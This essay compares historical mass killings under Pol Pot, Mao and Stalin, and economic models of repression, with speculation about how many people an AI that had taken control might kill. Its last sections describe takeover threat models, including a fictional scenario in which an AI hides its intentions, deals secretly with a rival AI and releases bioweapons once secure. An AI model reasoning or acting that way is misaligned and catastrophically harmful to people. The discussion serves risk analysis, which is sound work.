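Pol Pot controlled his movement much less securely than the movement controlled the country. Six zones held political, economic and military power, and their leaders had their own followers. Van der Maat argues that Pol Pot used the killing to break the zone leaders' power. The regime moved potential victims into areas that his rivals ran, then starved or killed them there along with local people. It demanded ruinous amounts of rice from the Northwest, a rival's base, and sent young peasants from the Southwest to take over other zones. By 1979 Pol Pot had purged the leaders of five of the six zones and more than half of the regime's highest-ranking members.

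Pol Pot left the East until last. Its leader, So Phim, had the support of communists who had trained in Vietnam, and early attempts to purge them had failed. When Pol Pot moved against So Phim in 1978, his troops rebelled, and Pol Pot's forces killed people across the zone indiscriminately. By then the official enemy had changed from city dwellers to "Khmer with a Vietnamese mind".

The order in which Pol Pot attacked the zones is good evidence for van der Maat's argument, because ideology alone does not explain why he went through the country rival by rival. However, the East borders Vietnam, which Cambodia was fighting by 1978, so a ruler who feared a fifth column would also have attacked the East then. As with Stalin, the attack may have made the danger worse. Officers from the Eastern Zone fled to Vietnam, came back with the invading army and formed the next government.

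Rivalry also leaves many of the deaths unexplained. People died of hunger and overwork in zones that Pol Pot's allies ran, where he had no rival to weaken.

| Period | Control over the population | Control inside the Khmer Rouge |
|---|---|---|
| April 1975 | The Khmer Rouge take the last cities | Zone leaders keep their own troops |
| 1976–77 | No armed rival operates among the population | Pol Pot purges most of the zones |
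| 1978 | Secure except in the East, where So Phim's troops rebel | Pol Pot destroys the last strong rival group |
| January 1979 | Vietnam takes the capital | Pol Pot flees |

Cambodia therefore contradicts the claim that killing falls once a regime has consolidated territory. It can't show whether killing falls once the leader has also consolidated rule, because Vietnam invaded within months of So Phim's defeat.

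### China, 1966–1971

Mao started the Cultural Revolution in 1966 by calling on students and workers to attack officials who, he said, had abandoned communism. Stanford News (2019) describes it as a rebellion from inside the party state, in which officials seized power from their own superiors. It reports the sociologist Andrew Walder's estimate that 1.6 million people died.

*Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder 2014) used the published histories of 2,213 cities and counties to work out who did the killing and when. It estimated that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died and 22 to 30 million were persecuted in some way. Roughly two in every thousand of China's approximately 731 million people died. The share in Cambodia was about a hundred times higher.

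The national total requires a lot of extrapolation, because the local histories record only about 233,000 deaths. Walder compared them with internal investigations for 103 places. In the southern region of Guangxi, the histories recorded about 63 percent of the deaths that investigators found. In 17 places elsewhere, the average was about 27 percent. If those 17 places were typical of the country, about 1.5 million people died.

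Control over local government changed hands quickly.

| Period | Who held control locally | Main form of killing |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1966 | Party governments, under attack by student and worker rebels | Rebels beat and kill individuals |
| January–March 1967 | Rebels overthrow more than three-quarters of local governments, and the army moves into 70 percent of places | Comparatively little |
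| Rest of 1967 | Often nobody, with new governments in only 18 percent of places by the end of the year | Rebel factions fight armed battles |
| 1968 to early 1969 | New "revolutionary committees" under military control, in 91.5 percent of places by November 1968 | The authorities' campaign to "cleanse the class ranks" |
| 1970 | Revolutionary committees almost everywhere | The authorities' "One Strike, Three Anti" campaign |

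Walder and Chu (2020) report that the army first intervened when Beijing sent troops to help the rebels consolidate a new local government, but the worst factional fighting came later, in the summer of 1967.

Walder could link 176,226 deaths to particular events. The authorities were responsible for 130,378 of these, or 74 percent. Rebels were responsible for 37,046, mostly in battles with other rebels, and responsibility for the rest is unclear. The campaign to cleanse the class ranks alone accounts for 96,109 deaths, about three times as many as the factional battles. Many of the campaign's victims died under interrogation or killed themselves, and the authorities executed others after political trials.

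Rebels took part in 56 percent of the recorded violent events, but a typical battle killed a few people, while a local campaign could kill dozens, so counting incidents would give a very different impression from counting deaths. The official histories also emphasise the rebels' destructiveness, so they probably don't exaggerate the authorities' share of the deaths. *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* finds the same sequence in rural areas, where an estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million people died and the vast majority of casualties came after the new local governments were in place.

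Most victims therefore died after their local government had regained control. Walder thinks the killing went far beyond what the authorities needed to end the rebellion. The killing fits the pattern of danger soon after a victory, since officials could now reach people who had been safe during the disorder.

Van der Maat's theory fits this timing poorly. He dates this mass killing to 1966, when Mao was in open conflict with his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, and had heard reports of a coup plot. Mao removed Liu from power that year, but most of the deaths came in 1968, too late if the purpose of the killing was to make the purge possible. A defender could answer that the party didn't formally expel Liu until October 1968 and that his followers still had to be dealt with in the provinces.

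The theory might work better at the local level. Revolutionary committees brought together army officers, rebel leaders and selected party officials, some of whom had recently been enemies. The campaigns first crushed the rebel organisations and then spread to people with suspect class origins, political pasts or foreign ties. Local leaders could have used these campaigns to secure their own positions even though Mao was no longer in danger. Valentino's account fits the choice of later victims well, but it doesn't explain why the killing peaked in 1968, because the party had regarded many of those people as class enemies since 1949.

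Killing did decline after this second consolidation. The 1970 campaign had about a third as many recorded victims of all kinds as the campaign to cleanse the class ranks, but only about a tenth as many deaths. As in the 1950s, the authorities continued to persecute people but killed fewer of them.

### When repression leads to more repression

Mao purged rivals with armed followers in 1954, 1959, 1966 and 1971, but none of these purges made him feel safe for long. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a general theory of why this might happen, in which repression makes a leader less likely to face a challenge but makes defeat more dangerous.

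In the model, a leader and an opponent compete for power, and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution may leave the winner without a challenger for a time, but it permanently gives him a reputation for killing rivals. Anyone who later defeats him has good reason to execute him, because he would probably kill again if he returned to power.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader loses one power struggle in five. He is certain to face another struggle in the next period if he spares his opponent, but the chance is only 50 percent if he kills him. Winners execute any loser who has killed a rival and spare the rest. The table shows the leader's chance of execution in the next period.

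| The leader's past | If he spares the opponent | If he kills the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Has never killed a rival | 0% | 10% |
| Has killed a rival | 20% | 10% |

A leader who has never killed an opponent is more likely to stay alive if he spares the one he faces. He might still kill him if he cares enough about staying in office, because the murder cuts his chance of losing power from 20 to 10 percent. After that first murder, he is more likely to stay alive if he kills again.

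Leaders' expectations matter as much as their records. If leaders expect every loser to be killed, a clean record gives no protection, the first row of the table becomes the same as the second, and everyone kills. In Egorov and Sonin's model, this outcome is always possible, while an outcome in which rivals spare each other is possible only under some conditions. When the punishment for losers is harsher, rivals can spare each other under a wider range of conditions, because a bad reputation is then more dangerous.

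The same fear affects whom a leader employs. An adviser may learn that the leader is in danger, and can either warn him or accept a reward from the opponent for hiding it. Let *a* be the chance that the adviser reads the situation correctly, *v* the chance that the leader is vulnerable, *w* the adviser's wage and *p* the punishment for a failed betrayal. An adviser who sees danger will betray the leader only for a reward greater than

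*w* + (*w* + *p*) × (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*) / (*va*)

Suppose the leader is vulnerable a quarter of the time and the punishment is as bad as losing three times the wage. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time will betray him for anything over 2.3 times the wage. One who is right only 60 percent of the time needs more than nine times the wage, because he is less sure the leader will fall. A leader who expects to die if he loses therefore prefers less able advisers, and makes worse decisions as a result.

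This suggests that a secure regime can also cause mass death through bad policy. Egorov and Sonin give the Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation of farming as examples of disastrous policies that better-informed subordinates could not stop. Leaders can starve enormous numbers of people this way without intending to kill them, and more control over the country makes such policies easier to impose.

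The model is about rivals, so it doesn't by itself explain why a government would massacre ordinary people. It also makes a reputation for killing permanent, which is hard to reconcile with Franco. He had executed tens of thousands of opponents, yet he appointed capable economic reformers in the late 1950s. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had fallen drastically by then, but in their model a leader who has killed a rival can't clear his record by stopping.

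A leader's natural death can end the cycle, because the next contenders may have clean records. Something similar happened in the Soviet Union, although Stalin's heirs had helped carry out his terror. After he died in 1953, they had the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot, but then stopped killing each other. Nikita Khrushchev demoted the colleagues who tried to remove him in 1957, and when others removed him in 1964, they let him retire.

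## Does a ruler who needs the population kill fewer people?

Stalin and Pol Pot killed people who could have dug coal, grown rice or served in the army, even though their governments depended on such work. Needing the population does seem to restrain rulers, but fear of losing power can easily outweigh that restraint. Governments that rely on oil revenue, and so need their people less, abuse them more on average. But not needing people doesn't give a ruler a reason to kill them, and most oil-exporting states have never carried out a mass killing.

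### The bandit who settles down

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled and heavily taxed much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and a roving bandit would soon have left.

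Olson argues that a bandit who is passing through takes everything, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to keep producing. He also gains by forbidding murder, since he cannot tax dead subjects. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also slaughter cattle that are worth more dead than alive.

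In an invented example, a ruler can either tax a subject every year or kill the subject and take possessions worth 12. The table shows how much tax the ruler can expect to collect before he loses power.

| Chance of losing power each year | Expected years of tax | Total from a subject who pays 3 a year | Total from a subject who pays 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 10 |
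| 50% | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The ruler gains by sparing a subject only if the total is above 12. A ruler who expects to be gone in two years has no financial reason to spare either subject, and one who expects to last ten years has no financial reason to spare the poorer one.

Olson stresses how long the ruler expects to last. An autocrat with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit, "and that is what he becomes." Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish a king long life, and why they often favoured dynasties, since a king who expects his son to inherit has reason to look further ahead. This reasoning also fits Claire Metelits's claim that insurgents become more coercive when a competitor starts living off the same district, because if they hold back this year, their rival may collect the benefit.

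The subjects' output matters just as much. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Such captives are safe from slavery, but their captors lose nothing by killing them. An AI with no use for human labour would also lose nothing by killing people.

The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a ruler can usually take people's possessions without killing them. Olson's theory is mainly about theft. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has a reason to steal and one less reason to protect people, but this doesn't explain why he would want to kill them.

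Fear may explain why a ruler who needs the population still kills. Suppose a ruler has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year and 100 subjects who each pay him 3 a year. He expects 30 from each over his rule, or 3,000 in all. Killing one subject costs him 1 percent of that, so he gains by killing anyone who adds more than one percentage point to the chance that he loses everything at once. If he expected to rule twice as long, each subject and the throne itself would both be worth twice as much to him, so the threshold would stay the same. Expecting a long rule does much more to discourage him from robbing his subjects than from killing those he suspects.

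A ruler can depend completely on the population but very little on any one person in it. In a country with a million taxpayers, the average taxpayer supplies a millionth of the revenue, so a very slight suspicion is enough to make someone worth killing. This calculation leaves out the survivors, who may work less or hide more of what they produce once the killing starts. The ruler may lose more revenue this way than from the deaths themselves.

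### When the wealth comes out of the ground

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) examines when a massacre would make the killers richer. Its model has two groups, one of which controls the government. In outline, the groups either share the country's wealth peacefully or fight over it. Whichever group ends up dominant can then kill members of the other, and the survivors divide what they produce.

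Some wealth comes from labour and some from *rents*, the income from selling oil, gas or diamonds minus the cost of extracting them. Killing workers reduces what labour produces but not the amount of oil, and it leaves fewer people with a claim to the oil money.

A much simpler, invented version shows the trade-off. A country has 60 winners and 40 losers. The winners collect 3 in tax from each loser and must share the rents equally among everyone alive. The table gives the winners' total income from rents and taxes.

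| Rents | Spare everyone | Kill half the losers | Kill all the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 200 | 240 | 210 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 285 | 300 |
| 400 | 360 | 360 | 400 |

With no rents, each loser's death reduces the winners' income. With rents of 400, each living person receives 4 and each loser pays only 3 in tax, so the winners earn more if all the losers are dead. In this example, the winners' income is always highest if they either spare all the losers or kill them all, because each death raises their share of the rents by more than the one before.

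Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killing is most likely where rents are large, labour productivity is low, groups are polarised, and institutions constrain how the rents are shared. In the illustration, if low productivity means each loser pays only 1 in tax, killing them all becomes profitable even with rents of 200. Polarisation might matter because a small minority claims little of the rents. With 95 winners, 5 losers and rents of 400, a complete massacre gains the winners only 5, compared with 40 in the table, and organising it could easily cost more.

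The most surprising prediction is that having to share rents can give winners a reason to kill. If the winners in the last row could keep all the rents, they would have 520 by sparing everyone and only 400 by killing all the losers, so they would have no financial reason to kill. A peace agreement that guarantees a defeated group its share of the oil money, but can't guarantee their lives, might therefore put them in more danger. Winners may also have to share because the losers would otherwise revolt. Complete control removes that pressure, which would leave the losers poorer but safer, so the expectation that killing declines after consolidation is mostly right for this particular motive.

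Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups. Both comparisons supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds, along with other main factors in the model. The comparison of ethnic groups is more useful because national figures don't identify which part of a population was in danger. But it is hard to tell from either comparison whether the killers acted for the reason in the model, because oil money also pays for armies and makes a government more worth fighting over.

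Many of the worst cases had little to do with oil. Seven of van der Maat's twelve mass killings in secure areas took place in China, Rwanda, Burundi and Cambodia, whose governments lived mainly off the work of peasants. The model can still explain these cases, because poor peasants produce little and low productivity is one of its risk factors. Scarce farmland can also have the same effect as oil, because killers can take their victims' fields. But with these explanations, the model fits almost any poor country, including the many that have had no massacre.

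### Do states that live on oil repress more?

The evidence is better on everyday repression, which is far more common than mass killing. In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) argue that repression reduces a government's tax revenue in two ways. People who are imprisoned or killed pay no tax, and people who see the state abusing others become less willing to pay. A government that sells oil can afford to lose this revenue.

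They tested this on 141 states between 1977 and 1999. Their main measure of abuse is an index from 0 to 8 that covers political killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. They counted a state as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export revenue, and they also tried using the value of oil and gas rents per person. Their controls included democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent and the previous year's level of abuse.

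Oil was associated with more abuse on both measures. The result was the same when DeMeritt and Young replaced their index with two others, one based on Amnesty International's reports and one on the US State Department's.

DeMeritt and Young also included a measure of how insecure each leader's job was. Insecure leaders were generally more abusive, but the effect was distinguishable from zero in only two of the six versions of the analysis. This is weak evidence against the view that leaders' insecurity drives violence against the public, because they also adjusted for war and dissent, which are part of what makes leaders insecure, and because ordinary repression may have different causes from massacres.

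The index combines killing with other abuses, so an oil state could score worse than its neighbour because it tortures more prisoners, even if it kills no more people. As with mass killing, the link between oil and repression has several possible explanations. A government with oil can buy its soldiers' loyalty, and its leaders have more to lose if they fall from power. Either could lead to more repression even if the government still needed its citizens' taxes.

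In *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, Bader and Daxecker (2015) argue that dependence on oil exports to the United States harms human rights more than dependence on exports to China, though critics often blame China for buying oil from abusive governments. If they are right, oil probably does harm in other ways besides replacing taxpayers, because that effect should be the same whichever country buys the oil.

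Governments with oil money can also buy obedience without violence. Those of Kuwait and Qatar need almost no tax from their citizens, yet they have mostly kept citizens quiet with public jobs and generous services rather than by killing them. Foreigners do most of the work in both countries but have far fewer rights than citizens. A state that needs people's labour therefore won't necessarily treat them well, since workers it can deport and replace have little power to demand good treatment.

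People without much economic value to a government may still be able to hurt it. Insurgents in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta could stop the flow of oil, and after trying repression, the government offered them an amnesty in 2009. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the government sent in the police and then the army after diamonds were discovered at Marange in 2006. It needed labour there and had the power to take it, so soldiers forced civilians to dig.

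### Rebels with money from outside

Rebels can also have income that doesn't depend on civilians. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* that funding from a foreign government greatly reduces rebels' incentive to win civilians over, because they no longer have to collect food and money from the population. Foreign money could therefore matter even if it didn't change who joins, which is the focus of Jeremy Weinstein's argument about rebel groups with plenty of resources.

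A foreign sponsor, unlike a diamond mine, can threaten to stop paying. Salehyan and colleagues expect democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies to care more about atrocities than other sponsors. They also expect more abuse when a rebel group has several sponsors, because no single one can restrain it. They compared foreign support with records of violence against civilians and found strong evidence that the kind of sponsor affects how rebels behave.

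In 2014, US policymakers were debating whether to send more weapons and training to Syrian rebels, and Wood applied the research to that debate in *Arming the Opposition*. Wood argues that a government that supports rebels weakens one restraint on them, their need for the local population. To replace that restraint, the government has to make its support depend on how the rebels treat civilians.

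Rebels who rely on civilians can still be violent toward them. ZANU, for example, depended on Zimbabwean villagers for supplies but still punished suspected "sellouts" among them. Relying on civilians gives rebels more reason both to keep them alive and to punish anyone who refuses to help.

### What price did Stalin put on a life?

Stalin's government badly needed workers and soldiers because it was trying to industrialise quickly and expected a war. *The Value of a Statistical Life in a Dictatorship*, by Weber, Castaneda Dower and Markevich, estimates how much that need mattered during the Great Terror. It finds that Stalin valued a citizen's life at an estimated $43,151, roughly 6 percent of the figure for the United States in the 1940s.

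The value of a statistical life, the measure they borrow, normally comes from what people will pay for their own safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $72 to reduce their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $720,000 to prevent one expected death, which is about the American figure the comparison implies.

Weber and colleagues inferred how Stalin weighed economic loss against security from whom his police killed. *Stalin and the value of a statistical death* (2018), an economics blog post, quotes their main assumption, that Stalin wanted his regime to survive in each region but also counted the economic loss from each death. Such a ruler keeps killing until the loss in output from one more death would be as large as the gain in security.

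Poles and Germans were the only ethnic groups with suitable data. Those near the border might have links with people on the other side, so the regime had more to fear from them than from those in the interior. If Stalin weighed output against security, he should have accepted more deaths in border regions. Weber and colleagues could therefore compare the number of victims in border and interior regions to estimate how much output he was willing to give up for a given gain in security. This was easier because the police picked many victims more or less at random from within a suspect group, so the number of deaths reflected a decision about the group rather than evidence about individuals.

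The estimate is in 1990 dollars. In *New Russian Economic History*, Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich put it at about $85,000 in 2019 prices and interpret it as the economic cost the regime accepted for its repression. Markevich worked on both studies.

The comparison with America is imperfect because the American figure measures how people valued their own safety, while Stalin's measures how a ruler valued other people's. Zhuravskaya and colleagues note that no estimate exists of how Soviet citizens valued their own lives. The Soviet Union was also much poorer, and people in poor countries can afford to pay less for safety. But according to the blog post, the values were substantially higher than Stalin's even in democracies at a similar level of development.

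A bigger problem is that the method assumes Stalin judged the danger reasonably well. If he greatly exaggerated it, he thought each killing made him more secure than it did. He may then have valued lives more highly than the estimate implies, and the killings would be evidence of fear more than of indifference. And if he killed Poles and Germans partly out of hatred, he was not making the trade-off between lives and security that the method is meant to measure.

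Even on this estimate, the value of a life was well above zero. A ruler can regard people as economically valuable and still have huge numbers of them shot if he thinks their deaths make him safer. R. W. Davies argues that the terror weakened the Soviet economy by disrupting the management of its enterprises, so Stalin seems to have suffered a real economic loss from it.

He also found ways to use people without treating them well. According to Gulag managers, prisoners produced 50 to 60 percent less than free workers, although they had fewer machines and worse conditions. Prisoners were only about 2 percent of the labour force in the early 1950s, but the camps may have mattered more as a threat than for their output. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a model by Miller and Smith in which the fear of prison lets the state take more of what free workers produce. If that model is right, the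 state's need for labour gave it a reason to be cruel.

Repression did not make Stalin's soldiers less obedient either. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov studied the records of individual Soviet soldiers in the Second World War. Those from places with more prewar repression were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to flee, but they won fewer medals for bravery, a sign that they showed less initiative.

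The famine of 1932–33 shows most clearly that a ruler can need what people produce without needing the people themselves. The Soviet government took grain from peasants to speed up industrialisation and left many of them with too little to live on. It also sold grain to hungry citizens for gold, which it used to pay for imports. In a study of Ukraine, Natalya Naumenko found that collectivisation explained up to 52 percent of the excess deaths and the weather no more than 8 percent. Excess mortality was lower in areas with industries the government prioritised.

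Peasants who grew the most grain did not get the same protection. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian found that excess mortality was higher in the Ukrainian regions that produced more grain. Economic need can't explain the whole pattern, because areas with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher excess mortality even after adjusting for expected harvests. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the government also wanted to punish Ukrainians for resisting collectivisation more than other groups had.

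By Olson's reasoning, a ruler who expected to stay in power for decades should have left the peasants enough grain to live on and plant the next crop. Stalin ruled for two more decades, but he wanted the factories built within a few years, and in the meantime his government put collecting grain ahead of keeping the peasants alive.

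## What do these patterns suggest about an AI that has taken control?

Stalin's government still needed peasants to plant the next crop, but a dominant AI with enough robots might not need anyone. Writers on AI takeover disagree about how many people it would kill, but several expect that once it was secure, it would have less reason to kill people as enemies but might kill them because they were in the way. If so, the worst of the killing could come after consolidation.

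### How many people might die?

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, calls the topic very speculative. He guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He also counts some changes to living people as death, such as an AI rewiring their brains without their consent so that they approve of it.

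He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Winning and keeping power | No figure | 5% | About 25% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% | No figure |

The figures for winning and keeping power apply only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to Greenblatt's overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about 51%.

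Industrial expansion matters most in Greenblatt's estimate. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might heat the oceans or strip the land until people could no longer survive. He thinks even a slight wish to keep people alive would usually prevent this, because sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and would use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He puts the chance that AIs would have such a wish at 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough if they did at 20%, which leaves a 68% chance that most people survive the expansion. He then raises this to about 75%, because some AIs might care much more about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

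Greenblatt doesn't divide the deaths into those before and after consolidation, but his figures roughly suggest that industrial expansion, which consolidation makes possible, would kill more people than winning and keeping power. Expansion would kill about 30% of people, mostly after the AIs were in control. Winning and keeping power would kill 25% in the 85% of cases where expansion doesn't cause extinction, or about 21% overall. He has said that he imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years, though extinction could take considerably longer.

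His estimates have changed over time. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. He became a bit more pessimistic after publishing his notes, and in the discussion below the Redwood Research notes he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to perhaps 35%.

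The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful about survival. Replying to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is more than 50%, and maybe 80% or higher. He argues that all of current civilisation needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. An AI seeking power wouldn't have to kill everybody to get it, and he thinks doing so deliberately would be wasteful.

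MacAskill's figure and Greenblatt's aren't far apart, since a 25% chance of extinction leaves a 75% chance of survival. But humanity could survive as a species even if billions of people died.

In the same discussion, a commenter called Linch doubts that a takeover would kill around 35% of people, and thinks under 5% or over 95% is more plausible. Others who expect one extreme or the other argue that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and either they would stop the AI while they still could or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. Armies, hospitals and power grids can limit deaths for a while, but once these systems fail, deaths may rise very suddenly.

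This objection doesn't necessarily change the average. If an AI were equally likely to kill everyone or no one, it would still kill half of all people on average. But there would be no long decline in killing. The death toll would either stay near zero or jump and then stop because almost nobody was left.

By 2026 such estimates had reached a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Greenblatt's 25% assumes that a takeover has already happened, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If takeover were the only route to extinction and Greenblatt were right, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover. For extinction within a decade, the chance of takeover would have to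 be even higher, because Greenblatt's figure covers 300 years.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, is vaguer about deaths in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He expects that if developers build superintelligence without better ways to align it, people will permanently lose control of it, and "most people could die". He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

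### Is indifference enough to kill everyone?

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. Living things contain energy that it could use. It might also enclose the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI had no interest in the people living there. The far greater supply of energy elsewhere in the universe wouldn't protect people, because an indifferent AI could take that as well.

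The argument depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people, since Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it, but he says this post doesn't argue for that claim.

In a comment on the post, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even very weak preferences could decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on animals, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in.

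Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to kill people for other reasons than out of indifference. AIs at war with each other might grab resources in a hurry, and a weak AI might carry out threats or kill people because it couldn't make them harmless any other way. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to get so far ahead that any such war would be short.

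People also disagree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humans. A reader of the Redwood Research notes pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might likewise always find a use for the galaxy that it preferred.

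Greenblatt answers that he means the kind of caring that makes someone give up a small share of what they have, however rich they are. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He is right about people, but this is weak evidence about AIs, because the disagreement is over whether AIs' preferences would resemble ours in this respect.

Greenblatt also thinks that a distant civilisation, perhaps one that an AI could reason about but never contact, might reward the AI for keeping people alive. Another reader replied that such a civilisation might prefer a preserved copy of humanity, or a zoo, to people living as they wished. Nobody has any evidence about these civilisations, so the possibility of a reward is a weak reason to expect people to survive.

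### A scenario in which the killing comes last

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development, has an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone, but only once nothing can threaten it anymore. The forecast presents this as one concrete possibility and also includes an ending in which people stay in control.

| Date in the scenario | The AIs' position | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
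| December 2027 | The American AI, Agent-5, advises the government, but people could probably still switch it off | It avoids open force and gains influence through good advice |
| 2028 | Agent-5 has almost complete control of its own computers, and secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart | Many people lose their jobs, but the economy booms and the government supports them |
| 2029 | Both AIs give way to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival | Medicine cures most diseases, and people live on a luxurious basic income |
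| Mid-2030 | Robots and factories have filled most of the available space | Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors |

Consensus-1 could have overpowered humanity well before 2030. It waits because it very much wants to succeed, and people trust it more with each quiet week. In the last few months, it builds around human settlements until it finds people too much of an obstacle.

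Greenblatt remarks that these killings made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of taking over. Killing people earlier wouldn't have helped either, because it would have risked a stronger human response when the AIs could just keep gathering power. Consensus-1 does scan its victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival, so it has a slight interest in people, though not enough to leave them alive.

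The scenario shows that peace after consolidation could have two very different explanations, although it is not evidence that an AI would behave as it describes. In 2029, an AI that intended to look after people forever and one that would kill them the following year could treat them equally well. A few quiet years under a human regime are at least some evidence that the leaders' fear or anger has passed, but they are much weaker evidence about the intentions of an AI that was never angry and is waiting until it needs the land.

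### Defection and hidden enemies

Published discussion of AI takeover includes some remarks about coups and colonial conquest but no systematic comparison with violent regimes. The comparison below is therefore mostly inference from the historical evidence, except where it cites a writer on AI.

In Kalyvas's account, armed groups kill civilians to stop them from helping a rival. If an AI had beaten all its rivals, people would have no rival to defect to. With enough cameras and robots, the AI could also restrain people who resisted instead of killing them. This is the best reason to think killing would fall after a takeover.

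The same victory would make careless killing less risky for the AI, because the survivors couldn't join another side. Kalyvas's theory wouldn't apply to an AI that didn't want people's obedience.

His theory may also be wrong about an AI that is still gaining control. It predicts that selective killing is most common where control is strong but incomplete. That makes sense for guerrillas, whose enemies already know they are violent. But an AI whose power depended on people trusting it, like Agent-5, could lose that power if people discovered a single murder. Greenblatt notes that an AI might also spare people to keep human allies for a while. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, since a weak AI may not be able to win without killing. So a takeover might cause few deaths at first either because the AI was kind or because it was very capable.

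Hidden enemies are a harder problem, because people who couldn't fight an AI might still build another one. Soares argues that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build a second, and that killing everyone seems easier than building a surveillance system that nobody could evade. This resembles Stalin's fear of a fifth column, except that the outside enemy, a rival AI, doesn't exist yet.

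Better information might not save people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would try to build a rival AI, and that the dominant AI judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It would identify 7,920 of them, but it would also wrongly suspect about 80 million other people. If it killed everyone it suspected, about 10,000 innocent people would die for every real enemy, and 80 enemies would still be alive. A human dictator could probably live with 80 hidden enemies, but an AI that thought one of them might be enough to destroy it could decide to kill everyone.

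But an AI could watch its suspects instead of killing them. A commenter on Soares's post argues that assigning several superintelligent police officers to every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the threat from humanity to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI might not have to watch people very closely, because building another superintelligence takes a great many computer chips, and factories and data centres are much easier to monitor than 8 billion people.

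On balance, the ease of surveillance seems the better argument if an AI is far ahead of humanity. It is weaker if the AI is only slightly ahead, or if it exaggerates the danger it faces, as Stalin seems to have done. Consensus-1 delayed its attack because of its concern with certainty, but the same concern could lead an AI to kill people over a risk that most human rulers would ignore.

### Rivals and subordinates

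Van der Maat linked mass killing in secure areas to elite rivalry in human regimes. The closest equivalent for a dominant AI would be competition with other AIs. If several AIs shared power, people would no longer contest their control of territory, but the AIs might still be far from settling which of them ruled.

Christiano's view that war between AIs is the greatest danger fits this pattern. He argues that going a few days faster would hardly matter to AIs as a whole, but could decide which one ended up with most of the resources. Greenblatt adds that in a race, sparing people could put any single AI at a disadvantage. He also thinks that if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one is more likely to gain from mass death, for example through a pandemic.

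If rival AIs killed people, the mechanism would differ from the one van der Maat describes, in which a massacre can divide the human followers of a leader's rivals. Killing people would help one AI defeat another only if people controlled something useful, such as land or power stations, or were fighting for one side. Once robots did all the work and fighting, rival AIs might have no reason to massacre people, although people could still die if a battle destroyed their food supply.

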